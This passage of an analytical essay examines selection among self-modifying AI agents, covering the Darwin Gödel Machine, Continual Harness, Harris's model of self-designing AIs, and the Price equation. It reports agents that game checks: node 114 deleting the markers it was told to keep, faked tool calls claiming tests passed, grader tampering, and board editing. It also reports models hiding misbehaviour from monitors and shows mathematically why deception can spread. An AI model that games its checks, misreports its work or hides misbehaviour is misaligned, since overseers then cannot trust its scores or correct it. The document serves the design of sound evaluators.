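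It is less clear how far the gains carry over to other models. Running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one percentage point is weak support. They also acknowledge that better language models may make some of this outer code unnecessary.

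### A perfect score without the work

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agents. When given a very long input, Claude sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result as plain text. For example, it reported that tests had passed when it had run none. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was fake. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding fakes. Once it had no fakes, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call.

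Over 150 iterations, an agent called node 96 reached 1.67 points by honest means. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried several ways of dealing with fake tool calls, such as deleting them from the output. Another agent, node 114, scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not identify fake tool calls, so the model could keep making them undetected.

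The researchers had hidden the functions that checked for fakes, and found this kind of cheating more common when agents could see those functions. But the checks relied on a log that the agent's own code produced, and hiding the checks did not protect that log. The obvious fix is for the surrounding program to record tool calls where no agent can edit the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest a broader safeguard for future systems, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

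The surrounding program still decided which agents became parents, and Node 114 did not escape or copy itself. But the program was relying on a false high score for Node 114, and an ordinary parent rule rewards high scores even when they are false.

### Is this still breeding?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who drew the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry rejects this judgement in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He points out that humans chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that success on them largely determines which agents reproduce, and that none of the agents reproduces in the wild.

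Boudry is right about who controls the copying, which makes this a breeder scenario. An agent writes its child's code, but the surrounding program prompts it to do so, tests the child, and stores or discards it. Zhang and colleagues put the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the code that agents can edit. If the program admitted no children, the archive would still hold only the starting agent after 80 iterations.

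Boudry's argument leans more on who sets the benchmarks, which is weaker ground. People set the test that node 114 passed, and its score was still worthless. Even with accurate scores, the benchmark isn't the only thing that decides which lineages grow. Suppose two agents both solve half of the tasks, and each makes four attempts at a child. The first produces four working children and the second produces two, all of which also solve half. The selection weights of parent and children add up to 2.1 for the first lineage and about 1.17 for the second. The next parent is therefore 1.8 times as likely to come from the first, although every agent has the same score. Reliable self-editing thus gives a lineage a fitness advantage that the benchmark table doesn't show. The advantage is welcome, since the researchers wanted agents to get better at editing themselves, and it works only through a program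 they control.

In Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three shift the argument from control to inspection. Even breeding under human control can go wrong, they maintain, because people will have to judge complex AIs by behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that controlling reproduction is enough. It doesn't make the Darwin Gödel Machine an ecosystem, and the two problems need different remedies. (The choice of evaluator has a section of its own.)

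### Designs that admit more rivalry

Some searches work better when variants compete with each other more directly, or when the standard for judging them changes as they improve. With either design, the user gives up some of the decisions they would make with AlphaEvolve.

A *novelty archive* keeps a variant because it differs from those already stored. Odd, mediocre variants can lead to better ones, as the two low scorers in the best SWE-bench lineage did. The engineer no longer requires a variant to be good at the task to persist. How much this matters depends on who or what measures the difference. AlphaEvolve measures simple properties of the code, such as length and complexity. Other systems use a language model to judge what people would find interesting, which moves part of the criterion from the engineer to the model. In either case, the search program copies the variants.

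*Population-based training* makes the copying decision separately for each network in the population. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes training many networks at once, each with its own hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns. Each network in training, called a worker, periodically compares its performance with that of the others. A worker that is doing badly copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better one, changes the hyperparameters slightly, and resumes training.

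"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" illustrates the benefit of its method with a toy problem. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (*x*² + *y*²), starting from *x* = *y* = 0.9. One worker's settings let it improve only *x*, and the other's only *y*. If they train separately, each brings one number to zero and stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If one worker can copy the other's progress and then change its settings, it can also reduce the second number and approach the maximum of 1.2. The same method gave faster learning and better final results on several games.

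The workers don't need a central program to coordinate them. This is still directed search, because an engineer writes the performance measure and the copying rule. But without a central program, there is no single point where someone could inspect a variant before it is copied, so an engineer who wants to stop one from spreading has to reach every worker that might copy it. Population-based training also favours whatever helps soonest. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), this greediness can lower performance later in training. Good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) high for much of the run, and population-based training can produce worse networks than these schedules do.

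In *coevolution*, the tests change along with the variants. The best-known example is the computer scientist Danny Hillis's work on sorting networks around 1990. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The best network anyone had designed for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons. When Hillis evolved networks against ordinary test lists, the best one used 65. He then let the test lists evolve too. Each "parasite" was a small set of lists that scored well when the network it was paired with failed to sort them. Networks that could sort only easy lists no longer scored well, and the best network used 61 comparisons.

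Hillis let the parasites determine the test cases, but he kept control of what counted as a right answer. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 checks establish whether a 16-number network works, however the parasites have evolved. Many tasks have no such final check. Zhang and colleagues propose evolving an agent's coding tasks together with the agent, which would require someone or something to decide what counts as a correct solution to each new task. If the agents made that decision, they would control a large part of the evaluator.

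In self-play, a closely related method, a system trains against versions of itself. Programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. The rules of the game determine who wins, and neither player can change them. But beating the current opponent doesn't necessarily mean a player has improved overall, because two players can keep overtaking each other by switching tactics, as in rock-paper-scissors. Testing them against a fixed set of opponents that never take part in training would reveal whether they are improving, though this requires some extra games.

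### Agents that revise themselves while they work

The systems above all test a variant before building on it. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes itself in the middle of a task and carries on. A *harness* is the software around a language model. In this system it consists of the main prompt, specialised sub-agents, a library of reusable skills, and a memory.

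The idea came from earlier work in which Gemini played Pokémon. People watched and rewrote its harness whenever it got stuck, and in May 2025 it completed Pokémon Blue. In later games, the developers let the model build more of the harness itself. Among other things, it found a loophole in its restricted environment that let it press buttons automatically, and turned the loophole into a general tool.

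Continual Harness removes the person from the loop. The agent starts with screen images, a text map and a few buttons. At regular intervals, a refiner reads the record of recent play and looks for problems such as walking in circles or failed tool calls. It then rewrites the prompt, repairs or deletes sub-agents, saves successful sequences as skills, and updates the memory. The agent and the refiner use the same model. The game never restarts, and the changes take effect on the next step.

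The results depend on the model. On Pokémon Emerald, the strongest Gemini model reached every milestone at a median cost of $130, compared with 98 percent for $215 with a bare harness. The weakest model reached 20 percent with the bare harness, but only 3 to 13 percent when it could revise itself. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to use the components properly. One plausible reason is that nothing screens out a weak model's bad edits before they take effect.

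Milestones measure the agent's progress, but they don't affect which edits stay, because the refiner can't see the list of milestones. Reversing the researchers' ranking of milestones would change nothing during a run. The outside evaluator no longer controls which edits stay at that stage, and the model that wrote an edit also judges whether to keep it.

Only one agent is changing here, so this isn't yet open selection, in which many agents copy themselves. A harness leaves a descendant only when somebody loads it into another run. In the experiments, the researchers started new runs from a harness that had done well, but they could have thrown it away. In a further experiment, Karten and colleagues updated the weights of a smaller model during play. A learned reward model scored its moves, and a stronger AI supplied better moves for the stretches that went badly. People designed this process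 but didn't approve each update.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness as a reason to assess whether AI systems contain a working evolutionary loop. They would look for replication or the creation of new instances, inherited material that persists, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to an outside environment. Continual Harness clearly has persistence and variation. In these experiments, the outside environment it could access was a video game, and it could create no new instances except its own sub-agents. The same harness on a cloud server with a payment card would need a new assessment.

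Two designs from August 2026 restore some of the missing control. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) keeps a proposed change out of the working harness until an evaluator has checked that the change is valid, improves current performance, and preserves what worked before. *Prime Agent* (2026) builds on Continual Harness and lets the agent request edits, but keeps the base prompt fixed. It saves every version with the reason for the change, so someone can undo it. An engineer could combine the two designs, using the evaluator to block faults that its tests cover and the saved versions to undo other harmful changes once somebody notices the damage.

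### Who decides in 2026

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine let agents edit more of the search loop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for self-modification editable. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested that agents might one day rewrite the archive and the parent rule. If an agent changes only how it writes edits, its edits may get better or worse, but the surrounding program can still reject them. Changing the parent rule would let the agent give its own lineage more descendants whatever its score, and Boudry's answer to Müller and colleagues would then no longer hold.

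*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of a whole lineage, or clade, rather than by one agent's score alone. This measure is closer to what selection over many generations acts on, but the evaluator still does the measuring. Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while it works on a software problem, much as Continual Harness does while playing a game.

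If a company used its own AI model for research on new models, under human supervision, the share of that research the model led would be a poor guide to who decides which new models to train and which to keep. The model could run most of the experiments while people chose every successor. It could also run few experiments and still greatly influence the choice, if people routinely approved whichever successor its evaluations ranked first.

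## Choosing an evaluator when AIs design their successors

People can control which AIs are copied and still depend on the AIs to supply the candidates. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which AIs write their own successors and people decide only how much computing each AI's successors get. This is a breeder scenario, because the model assumes that humans control reproduction. The population can still go badly wrong, depending on what people reward and what the AIs propose.

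### Programs on a tree

Harris, a neuroscientist, starts from a standard model in biology, in which types of organism reproduce at different rates and their offspring sometimes mutate into another type. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. There are also so many possible programs that a lineage will practically never return to an earlier one. (The number of different programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.) Harris therefore arranges the programs in an infinite tree that starts from one root program, where each program branches into the successors it might propose and no branch leads back to an earlier program.

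Two sets of numbers drive the process:

- *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m*, when it proposes a successor, proposes program *n*. For each *m*, these probabilities add up to 1. They follow from the program's code, and people can't set them.
- *f*ₘ is the fitness of program *m*, the amount of computing that people allot to its successors. It can be zero or any positive number. With a fitness of 2, each unit of the program gives rise to two units of successors.

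If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the update rule is

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

The equation multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, then divides the result among its possible successors according to their probabilities. The mathematics is the same whether people base fitness on how well a program does a job, on a conversation with it, or on tests of the successors it produces.

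A program's own fitness determines how many successors it gets, but not how good they are. For long-run success Harris defines the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of program *n*, and let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the total amount of its descendants *s* generations later. The lineage exponent is

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞,

which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. It equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the lineage's mean fitness. In some lineages this average never settles, because long good spells alternate with even longer bad ones, and Harris then works with its upper and lower limits.

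### A small tree with numbers

Take an invented tree whose root has a fitness of 1 and proposes program A or program B with equal probability. A has a fitness of 4 but designs poorly, so all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. One unit of the root then leads to these amounts:

| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage | A's share | Mean fitness |
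|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 128 | 1.5% | 1.98 |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2. A's high fitness multiplies its lineage once, while B's descendants double every generation. An evaluator that kept only the top scorer of generation 1 would have kept A and lost B's better lineage.

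Harris proves that if one lineage has a higher exponent than the rest of the population combined, its share goes to 100 percent. (If some exponents don't converge, he compares the lineage's lower limit with the upper limit of the rest.) He also proves that a successor's exponent can't exceed its parent's, since the successor's descendants are also the parent's. The root therefore has the highest exponent in the tree, and the share of any lineage with a lower exponent goes to zero.

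One of Harris's examples shows how severe this winnowing can be. Each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the size of the step halves every generation. The root has a fitness of 1 and an exponent of 2. After one step down, a lineage's exponent can be at most 1, and after a step up and then a step down, it can be at most 1.5. In the long run, only the descendants of programs that took the upward step every time make up an appreciable share of the population, although programs just off that path are almost as fit.

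### Human control does not guarantee rising fitness

Suppose each program, starting with the root, can propose only one successor. Each successor could have half the fitness of its parent, so that fitness falls towards zero. People control the fitness function throughout, but each generation contains only one program, so they have no alternatives to select from. They could raise the fitness values by allotting more computing to the bad programs, but that wouldn't make the programs any better.

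An AI may design a successor worse than itself. Harris notes that a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step towards later success, and a designer can also be bad at its job. Mean fitness can fall in biology too, if mutation is strong enough. The next section uses the Price equation, which separates the effect of selection from that of mutation.

Harris's remedy is to let programs make locked copies of themselves. A *locked copy* has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. Each copy counts as a new point on the tree, so the process still never returns to an earlier point. His condition, *η-locking*, is that every program proposes a locked copy of itself with probability at least *η*, where *η* is a fixed number greater than zero. If the fitness of reachable programs has a finite upper limit, mean fitness then converges to the highest reachable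 value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

If every program in the small tree puts 10 percent of its successors into locked copies, the root passes on 0.45 units each to A and B. In generation 2, A leaves 0.18 units of locked copies with a fitness of 4, which quadruple every generation. By generation 10 they amount to about 11,800 units, compared with 105 for everything else, and mean fitness is 3.98. Without locking, mean fitness would have approached 2, because A's high fitness would not have lasted beyond A.

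The proof is similar and starts with any fitness level just below the maximum, such as 3.9 in this tree. Locked copies with a fitness above 3.9 multiply by more than 3.9 per generation, and all their descendants stay in that group. Outside the group, programs with a fitness of 3.9 or less multiply by at most 3.9. At least a tenth of the successors of unlocked programs above 3.9 join the locked group, so at most 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 successors per program remain outside it. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any level closer to 4.

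The drawback of this kind of success is that locked copies take over, so almost all the computing eventually goes to programs that have stopped designing anything new. An archive kept by the surrounding program, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, preserves good versions without this drawback, because an archived agent can still become a parent of new variants. Harris's theorem as it stands doesn't cover such archives, though the reason for keeping old versions is the same.

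A weaker condition is that every program has a probability of at least *η* of proposing some successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the running geometric mean of fitness eventually stays at or above *η* times the highest reachable value. With *η* = 0.1 and a maximum of 4, that floor is 0.4, and mean fitness may rise and fall forever.

Locking also fails if fitness has no upper limit. Harris imagines a main line of programs whose fitness grows extremely fast. Of each program's successors, a share *η* are locked copies, a small share are the next program on the line, and the rest are failures with a fitness of zero. The newest program is so much fitter than everything before it that its successors far outnumber all the older locked copies. If each of the first two shares is 10 percent, nearly 80 percent of the population has zero fitness in every late generation, but mean fitness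 still grows without limit, so tracking only the mean would hide the failures.

An engineer can prevent this by capping how much computing any program's successors receive per unit of that program. A finite budget alone isn't enough, because one program could still receive almost all of it. But once two programs have both reached the cap, the evaluator can no longer favour one over the other.

### From fitness to usefulness

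So far, nothing guarantees that fit programs are useful to people. Harris treats a program's usefulness *U* as partly unpredictable, even to someone who knows its fitness and its code. He defines μ(*f*) as the expected usefulness of a program with fitness *f*. He proves that the average usefulness of all running programs converges to μ(*f*\*), where *f*\* is the highest reachable fitness, if μ is continuous and bounded, fitness is bounded, and locking is in place.

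This is reassuring only if μ(*f*\*) is high. If the highest scores come mainly from flattery or tricks, programs with middling fitness might be the most useful. The theorem would still hold, but the population would converge to whatever the top scorers typically deliver.

A single catastrophic program can also break the link. In Harris's example, usefulness equals the logarithm of fitness, so it is minus infinity when fitness is zero. One such program then outweighs all the good ones, however small its share. In a finite example, an ordinary program is worth 1 and a catastrophic one is worth minus 10 million, so a catastrophic share of one in a million brings the average down to about −9. The average recovers as that share shrinks further, provided the damage has some limit. But an average over a late generation leaves out a catastrophe in generation 3, which people might not survive.

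### Why deception can pay

The result that bears most directly on the choice of evaluator divides fitness into two parts. Each program has some ability *c* and some way of deceiving its evaluators *d*, and its fitness is the sum

*f*(*c*, *d*) = *f*_C(*c*) + *f*_D(*d*).

The two traits are inherited independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design an able successor. Harris proves that, with locking and bounded fitness, the mean of each part of fitness converges to its own maximum. Locking drives total fitness to the highest reachable value. Because the traits vary independently, that value combines the greatest ability with the most rewarding deception, so the population's average can't reach it unless both parts average their maximums.

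Deception can spread even when an evaluator rewards mostly ability. Suppose ability adds up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. An honest program with full ability then has a fitness of 10, and an equally able, fully deceptive one has 12. If locked copies of both start in equal numbers, the ratio of deceptive to honest copies grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation and reaches about 95 to 1 after 25 generations.

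The result depends heavily on the assumption that deceiving people doesn't make a program less able. If the computing used for deception did reduce ability, no program could have both the greatest ability and the greatest deception. Selection would settle on programs with the highest sum of the two, which might deceive people a little or not at all.

It also depends on deception adding to fitness. Boudry thinks deception currently reduces fitness, because AI companies respond to it by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If he's right, *f*_D is negative for deceptive programs, and the same theorem implies that selection favours honest ones. But a company can penalise only the deception it notices. If a deception adds 2 to fitness when it goes unnoticed and subtracts 10 when someone catches it, it raises fitness on average whenever evaluators catch fewer than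 one case in six. Penalties also select for the deception that is hardest to catch. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry raises a more basic objection. In biology, he points out, a deceiver gains something in survival or reproduction, but a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He concludes that such models produce only the appearance of deception. This may well be right about a chatbot answering questions. But Harris's theorem applies to a setting in which future copies do depend on the evaluator's impression, and it requires no intention or self-interest, only a heritable trait that brings a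 program more computing. Boudry accepts that selection can produce deception without any intent if deception is heritable and raises fitness over many generations. He and Harris therefore disagree more about whether anyone is running a process that satisfies the theorem's assumptions than about the theorem itself.

### Would an automatic test be safer?

Harris provisionally advises keeping fitness bounded and basing it on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. If no person's opinion affects which programs get copied, a program gains no descendants by misleading people. He concedes that programs might still exploit the test, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*.

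That concession is larger than it looks, because the proof doesn't require *d* to be deception of a person. If *d* is skill at exploiting an automatic test, the same steps show that selection maximises ability and exploitation together. The Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114, which got a perfect score by removing the markers that its test relied on, would have a high *d*. Locking would then preserve this kind of cheating just as it preserves real ability.

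AI agents have often targeted the automatic systems that grade them. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 that gave about 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity task each. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Reasoning models that couldn't beat a chess engine also sometimes edited the board. Neither case establishes how the behavior arose, as Brennan and colleagues say of the OpenAI agents, so neither is evidence that selection among variants produced it. The cases do show that agents can still attack the grading process when people are removed from it.

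If exploiting tests and misleading people stay separate skills, there is a good reason to follow Harris's advice and prefer an automatic test. A program that exploits a bug in a test is less dangerous than one that is good at misleading people, because the bug is specific to that test and can be repaired, whereas skill at misleading people is useful almost anywhere. But the two skills may not stay separate. In a 2025 experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, models that had learned to exploit coding tests went on to behave badly in unrelated safety tasks.

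An objective criterion can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study agents that choose between two actions in an uncertain environment. An agent takes the first action with probability *f*, and that action succeeds with probability *p*. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* equals *p*, and otherwise the growth it loses per generation is

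*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose an agent starts at *f* = 0.4 and the environment changes so that 0.6 is best, as in Lo and Zhao's simulations, but the evaluator wrongly treats 0.8 (a value invented for this example) as best. In each generation the agent produces some variants closer to 0.8, the evaluator keeps the closest, and the agent then moves a little further in the same direction. The measured score improves throughout, but the true loss falls from 0.081 to zero as *f* passes 0.6 and then rises to 0.105, which is worse than at the start.

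Lo and Zhao prove that the true loss never disappears when the target is wrong, and that trying more variants per generation only brings the agent to that target sooner. A larger search therefore doesn't fix a doubtful evaluator. In this example, stopping early would have been far better than searching longer, but knowing when to stop requires a separate measure of real performance.

In Lo and Zhao's model the population as a whole recovers, because a second lineage already behaves correctly and each lineage grows according to its real success rather than the evaluator's judgment. The closer the wrong target is to the right one, the slower the recovery. This result supports handing selection over to the world only if what succeeds there is what people want, as the model assumes. The non-sorting remnants in the shared memory were very successful, but they were not what people wanted.

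### Rules that a score should not outweigh

A test can measure a program's performance correctly without measuring how the program achieves it. Brennan and colleagues model agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these two actions for all copies, and copies that took the other leave no descendants.

If the test rewards only task completion, following the rule only slows a lineage's growth. A lineage in which 20 percent of the copies follow it grows 0.8 times as fast per generation as one that ignores it, so after ten generations it is about 11 percent of the size. Later the agents may enter an environment that rewards following the rule instead of pursuing the task in one generation out of five. A lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time this happens. The fastest-growing lineage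 there has 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though each copy makes the rewarded choice only 68 percent of the time.

The all-or-nothing outcome is harsh, and Brennan and colleagues say the best division can change when they relax it. Their result about weighted scores may be more useful for designing an evaluator. If the score is a weighted sum of task performance and good conduct, and the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even when people never want anyone to break it. A strict prohibition doesn't have this problem, but a mistaken one can be harmful because experience can't correct it.

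For rules that a program must never break, this favours an evaluator that rejects every violator, whatever its score. The timed trial of sorting routines already rejects routines that don't sort, however fast they are. Where people would accept some trade-off, a score is better. Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn the trade-off from what people reward. Such learning converges to human judgements if the rewards express them, but later training on task completion alone can undo it. If the agent remembers everything, doubling the earlier experience about doubles the amount of later training needed to undo what it learned.

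Human reviewers can also be used so that variants gain no advantage by deceiving them. A reviewer's opinion affects selection only if it changes which variants get copied relative to others. If reviewers inspect a sample of variants and can only stop the whole run, a variant that fools them gains nothing over its rivals, because either all of them continue or none do. This protection weakens if the engineers keep restarting with new settings until a run passes, because they are then selecting among runs.

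### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified, and some of its omissions could change the results. AIs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or react to one another, but the agents in the OpenAI evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If programs could help each other pass tests, or sabotage each other, a program's fitness would depend on which others were running, so a fixed number *f* would no longer describe it.

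Programs in the model also can't adapt their designs to what people do, and people don't respond to what the programs do. An AI that noticed what its testers liked could aim its next successor at them directly, so deception might appear without generations of selection. On the other hand, a company that found a trick could change the test, and a trait that once raised fitness might then lower it. Harris's fitness function never changes, so his theorems don't say which side would stay ahead. (Evaluators that AI successors themselves replace come up in a later section.)

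The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an older one. Developers routinely do both, and once lineages share code, Harris's results about whole lineages are little help in predicting which code persists.

His theorems also describe what happens after unlimited time and don't include how fast it happens. In the small tree, ten generations were enough because the fitness differences were large. A program with a 1 percent advantage over a rival needs about 463 generations to go from equal numbers to outnumbering it 100 to 1. Many directed searches stop long before that, so a small reward for deception might do little harm in a short search but great harm in one that runs for years.

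### Tests of behaviour and rare failures

Every evaluator discussed so far faces the problem that Müller and colleagues raised in their reply to Boudry, that tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses. In general, the 95 percent limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, so it would take about 3 million such trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses.

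A system that fails 0.1 percent of the time does more harm than good if each failure does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good. This is the finite form of Harris's catastrophic program. A long clean record may therefore be almost no evidence that a system does more good than harm.

Selection makes the record even less informative. Suppose 100 variants all have a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, and each goes through 3,000 trials. About five will have no failures, and an evaluator that keeps only those will have chosen variants that are no safer than the others. Fresh trials on the chosen variants correct for this. But each successor is a new program, so its parent's trials don't count toward its own record, and testing has to start again every generation.

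All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. A fault that appears only after a certain date, or only when the system isn't being tested, won't show up in 3,000 trials or in 3 million. If those trials are clean, the formula gives upper limits on the failure rate of about 0.1 percent and one in a million, but the true rate could be far higher in real use. For such faults, evaluators need other evidence, such as an inspection of the code or the system's internal workings, or a limit on how much damage the system can do.

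Boudry replies that for millennia breeders chose dogs by their visible traits without knowing any genetics or embryology. He grants that judging AIs by their behaviour is probably unavoidable and "not without risk". The history does show that a breeder can get far without understanding the mechanism. But a dog with a rare hidden fault harms a few people or animals at worst, and breeders had generations to notice it. Thousands of copies of one program can have the same fault and meet the condition that triggers it on the same day.

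Müller and colleagues also object, in Boudry's summary, that breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas evolvable AI will probably be selected for greater cognitive capacity. Boudry answers that chess computers have been far stronger than any human for years and are no harder to control. That is a fair reply to the claim that ability alone makes a system uncontrollable. But a traditional chess program can only choose moves, so it can only get a better result by playing better. The reasoning models that edited the board could change the position without making a legal move, and did so against an opponent they couldn't beat.

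## Calculating when copying outruns evaluation

In Harris's model, people allocate computing power to every program in every generation, so no program multiplies unless they decide it should. A real system may go longer between evaluations. If an evaluator runs once a week and a variant can copy itself once an hour, the variant has 168 chances to copy itself before the evaluator scores it again. An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s is the starting point for calculating whether the evaluator still determines which variants spread.

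### The Price equation

The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one round to the next. Frank (2012) derives it in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

Let *q*ᵢ be variant *i*'s share of the population, *w*ᵢ its fitness (Harris's *f*), and *z*ᵢ the value of the trait, which can be anything measurable. Average fitness is *w̄* = Σ*q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ. In the next round, a share *q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w̄* of the population descends from variant *i*, whatever those descendants are like. Write *z*ᵢ′ for their average trait value and Δ*z*ᵢ for *z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ. The overall average then changes by

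Δ*z̄* = Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ′ − Σ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ.

Subtracting Σ*q*ᵢ′*z*ᵢ and adding it back gives

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ,

and putting in the definition of *q*ᵢ′ turns this into

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The part with the covariance is the *selection term*. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The other part is the *transmission term*. E is an average over the population, so this term is the average difference in *z* between descendants and the variants they came from, with each variant weighted by its fitness. Frank stresses that it includes everything other than selection, from biased mutation to a lightning strike.

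Suppose half of a population are honest workers, which spend all their time on the task, and half are self-copiers, which spend some of that time copying themselves. Let *z* be 0 for a worker and 1 for a copier, so that its average is the copiers' share, 50 percent. If workers leave 1.2 descendants each and copiers 0.8, the selection term is −0.1, which lowers the copiers' share by 10 percentage points. But if one in six of the workers' descendants is a copier, the transmission term is +0.1 and the share stays at 50 percent, even though selection favours the workers in every round. Copying the workers more faithfully would help as much as making the evaluator stricter.

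Weighting by fitness matters when estimating the transmission term from data. Frank imagines very sick individuals who have no offspring, but whose offspring would be abnormal if they had any. An unweighted average would include a bias that never reaches the next generation. An engineer estimating how often workers turn into copiers should likewise count only the successors that ran, not those that variants proposed but nobody started.

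If the trait is fitness itself and all descendants are exact copies, the transmission term is zero and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Harris derives in the same way before he turns to self-designing AIs. But fitness here is the number of descendants, not the evaluator's score. If *z* is the score, the same equation gives a falling average score whenever high scorers leave fewer descendants than low scorers.

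### Weight and copying

Suppose each round starts with an evaluation, and the variants can copy themselves from then until the next one. A variant's fitness is then a product,

*w*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the weight the evaluator gives the variant, in places per existing copy, and *c*ᵢ is the number of copies that each place has turned into by the end of the round. A variant with a weight of 2 whose copies each become 3 has a fitness of 6.

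A trait that the evaluator disfavours spreads if its advantage in copying exceeds its loss in weight. For copiers and workers, the condition is

*c*(copier)/*c*(worker) > *e*(worker)/*e*(copier).

These two ratios are the *c* and *e* of the reversed-ranking test. In that test *c* was fixed, but *c* depends on how many copying cycles fit between two evaluations. Suppose the evaluator favours honest workers by 10 percent a round, and self-copiers gain 1 percent on them per cycle. With *n* cycles in a round, the ratio of copiers to workers is multiplied by 1.01ⁿ/1.1 each round.

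| Cycles per round | Copiers' gain from copying | Change in ratio of copiers to workers, per round | Copiers, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.4% | × 0.994 | Slowly die out |
| 10 | 10.5% | × 1.004 | Pass half in round 1,096 |
| 20 | 22.0% | × 1.109 | Pass half in round 45 |
| 50 | 64.5% | × 1.495 | Pass half in round 12 |

The break-even point is ln 1.1/ln 1.01, or about 9.6 cycles between evaluations. Only this interval differs from row to row; the variants and the evaluator's preference stay the same. *Artificially selecting microbial communities*, an essay on breeding whole groups of microbes, treats the length of a selection round as a design decision, and here that length determines which type wins.

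Just above the break-even point, at 10 cycles per round, the copiers' share rises only from 1 to about 1.5 percent in the first 100 rounds. In a small population, chance could easily hide that increase.

The break-even point also depends on how well the evaluator distinguishes copiers from workers. If it identifies only half of the copiers and treats the rest as workers, its effective preference for workers drops from 10 percent to just under 5, and the break-even point drops to about 4.7 cycles. The evaluator then needs to run about twice as often.

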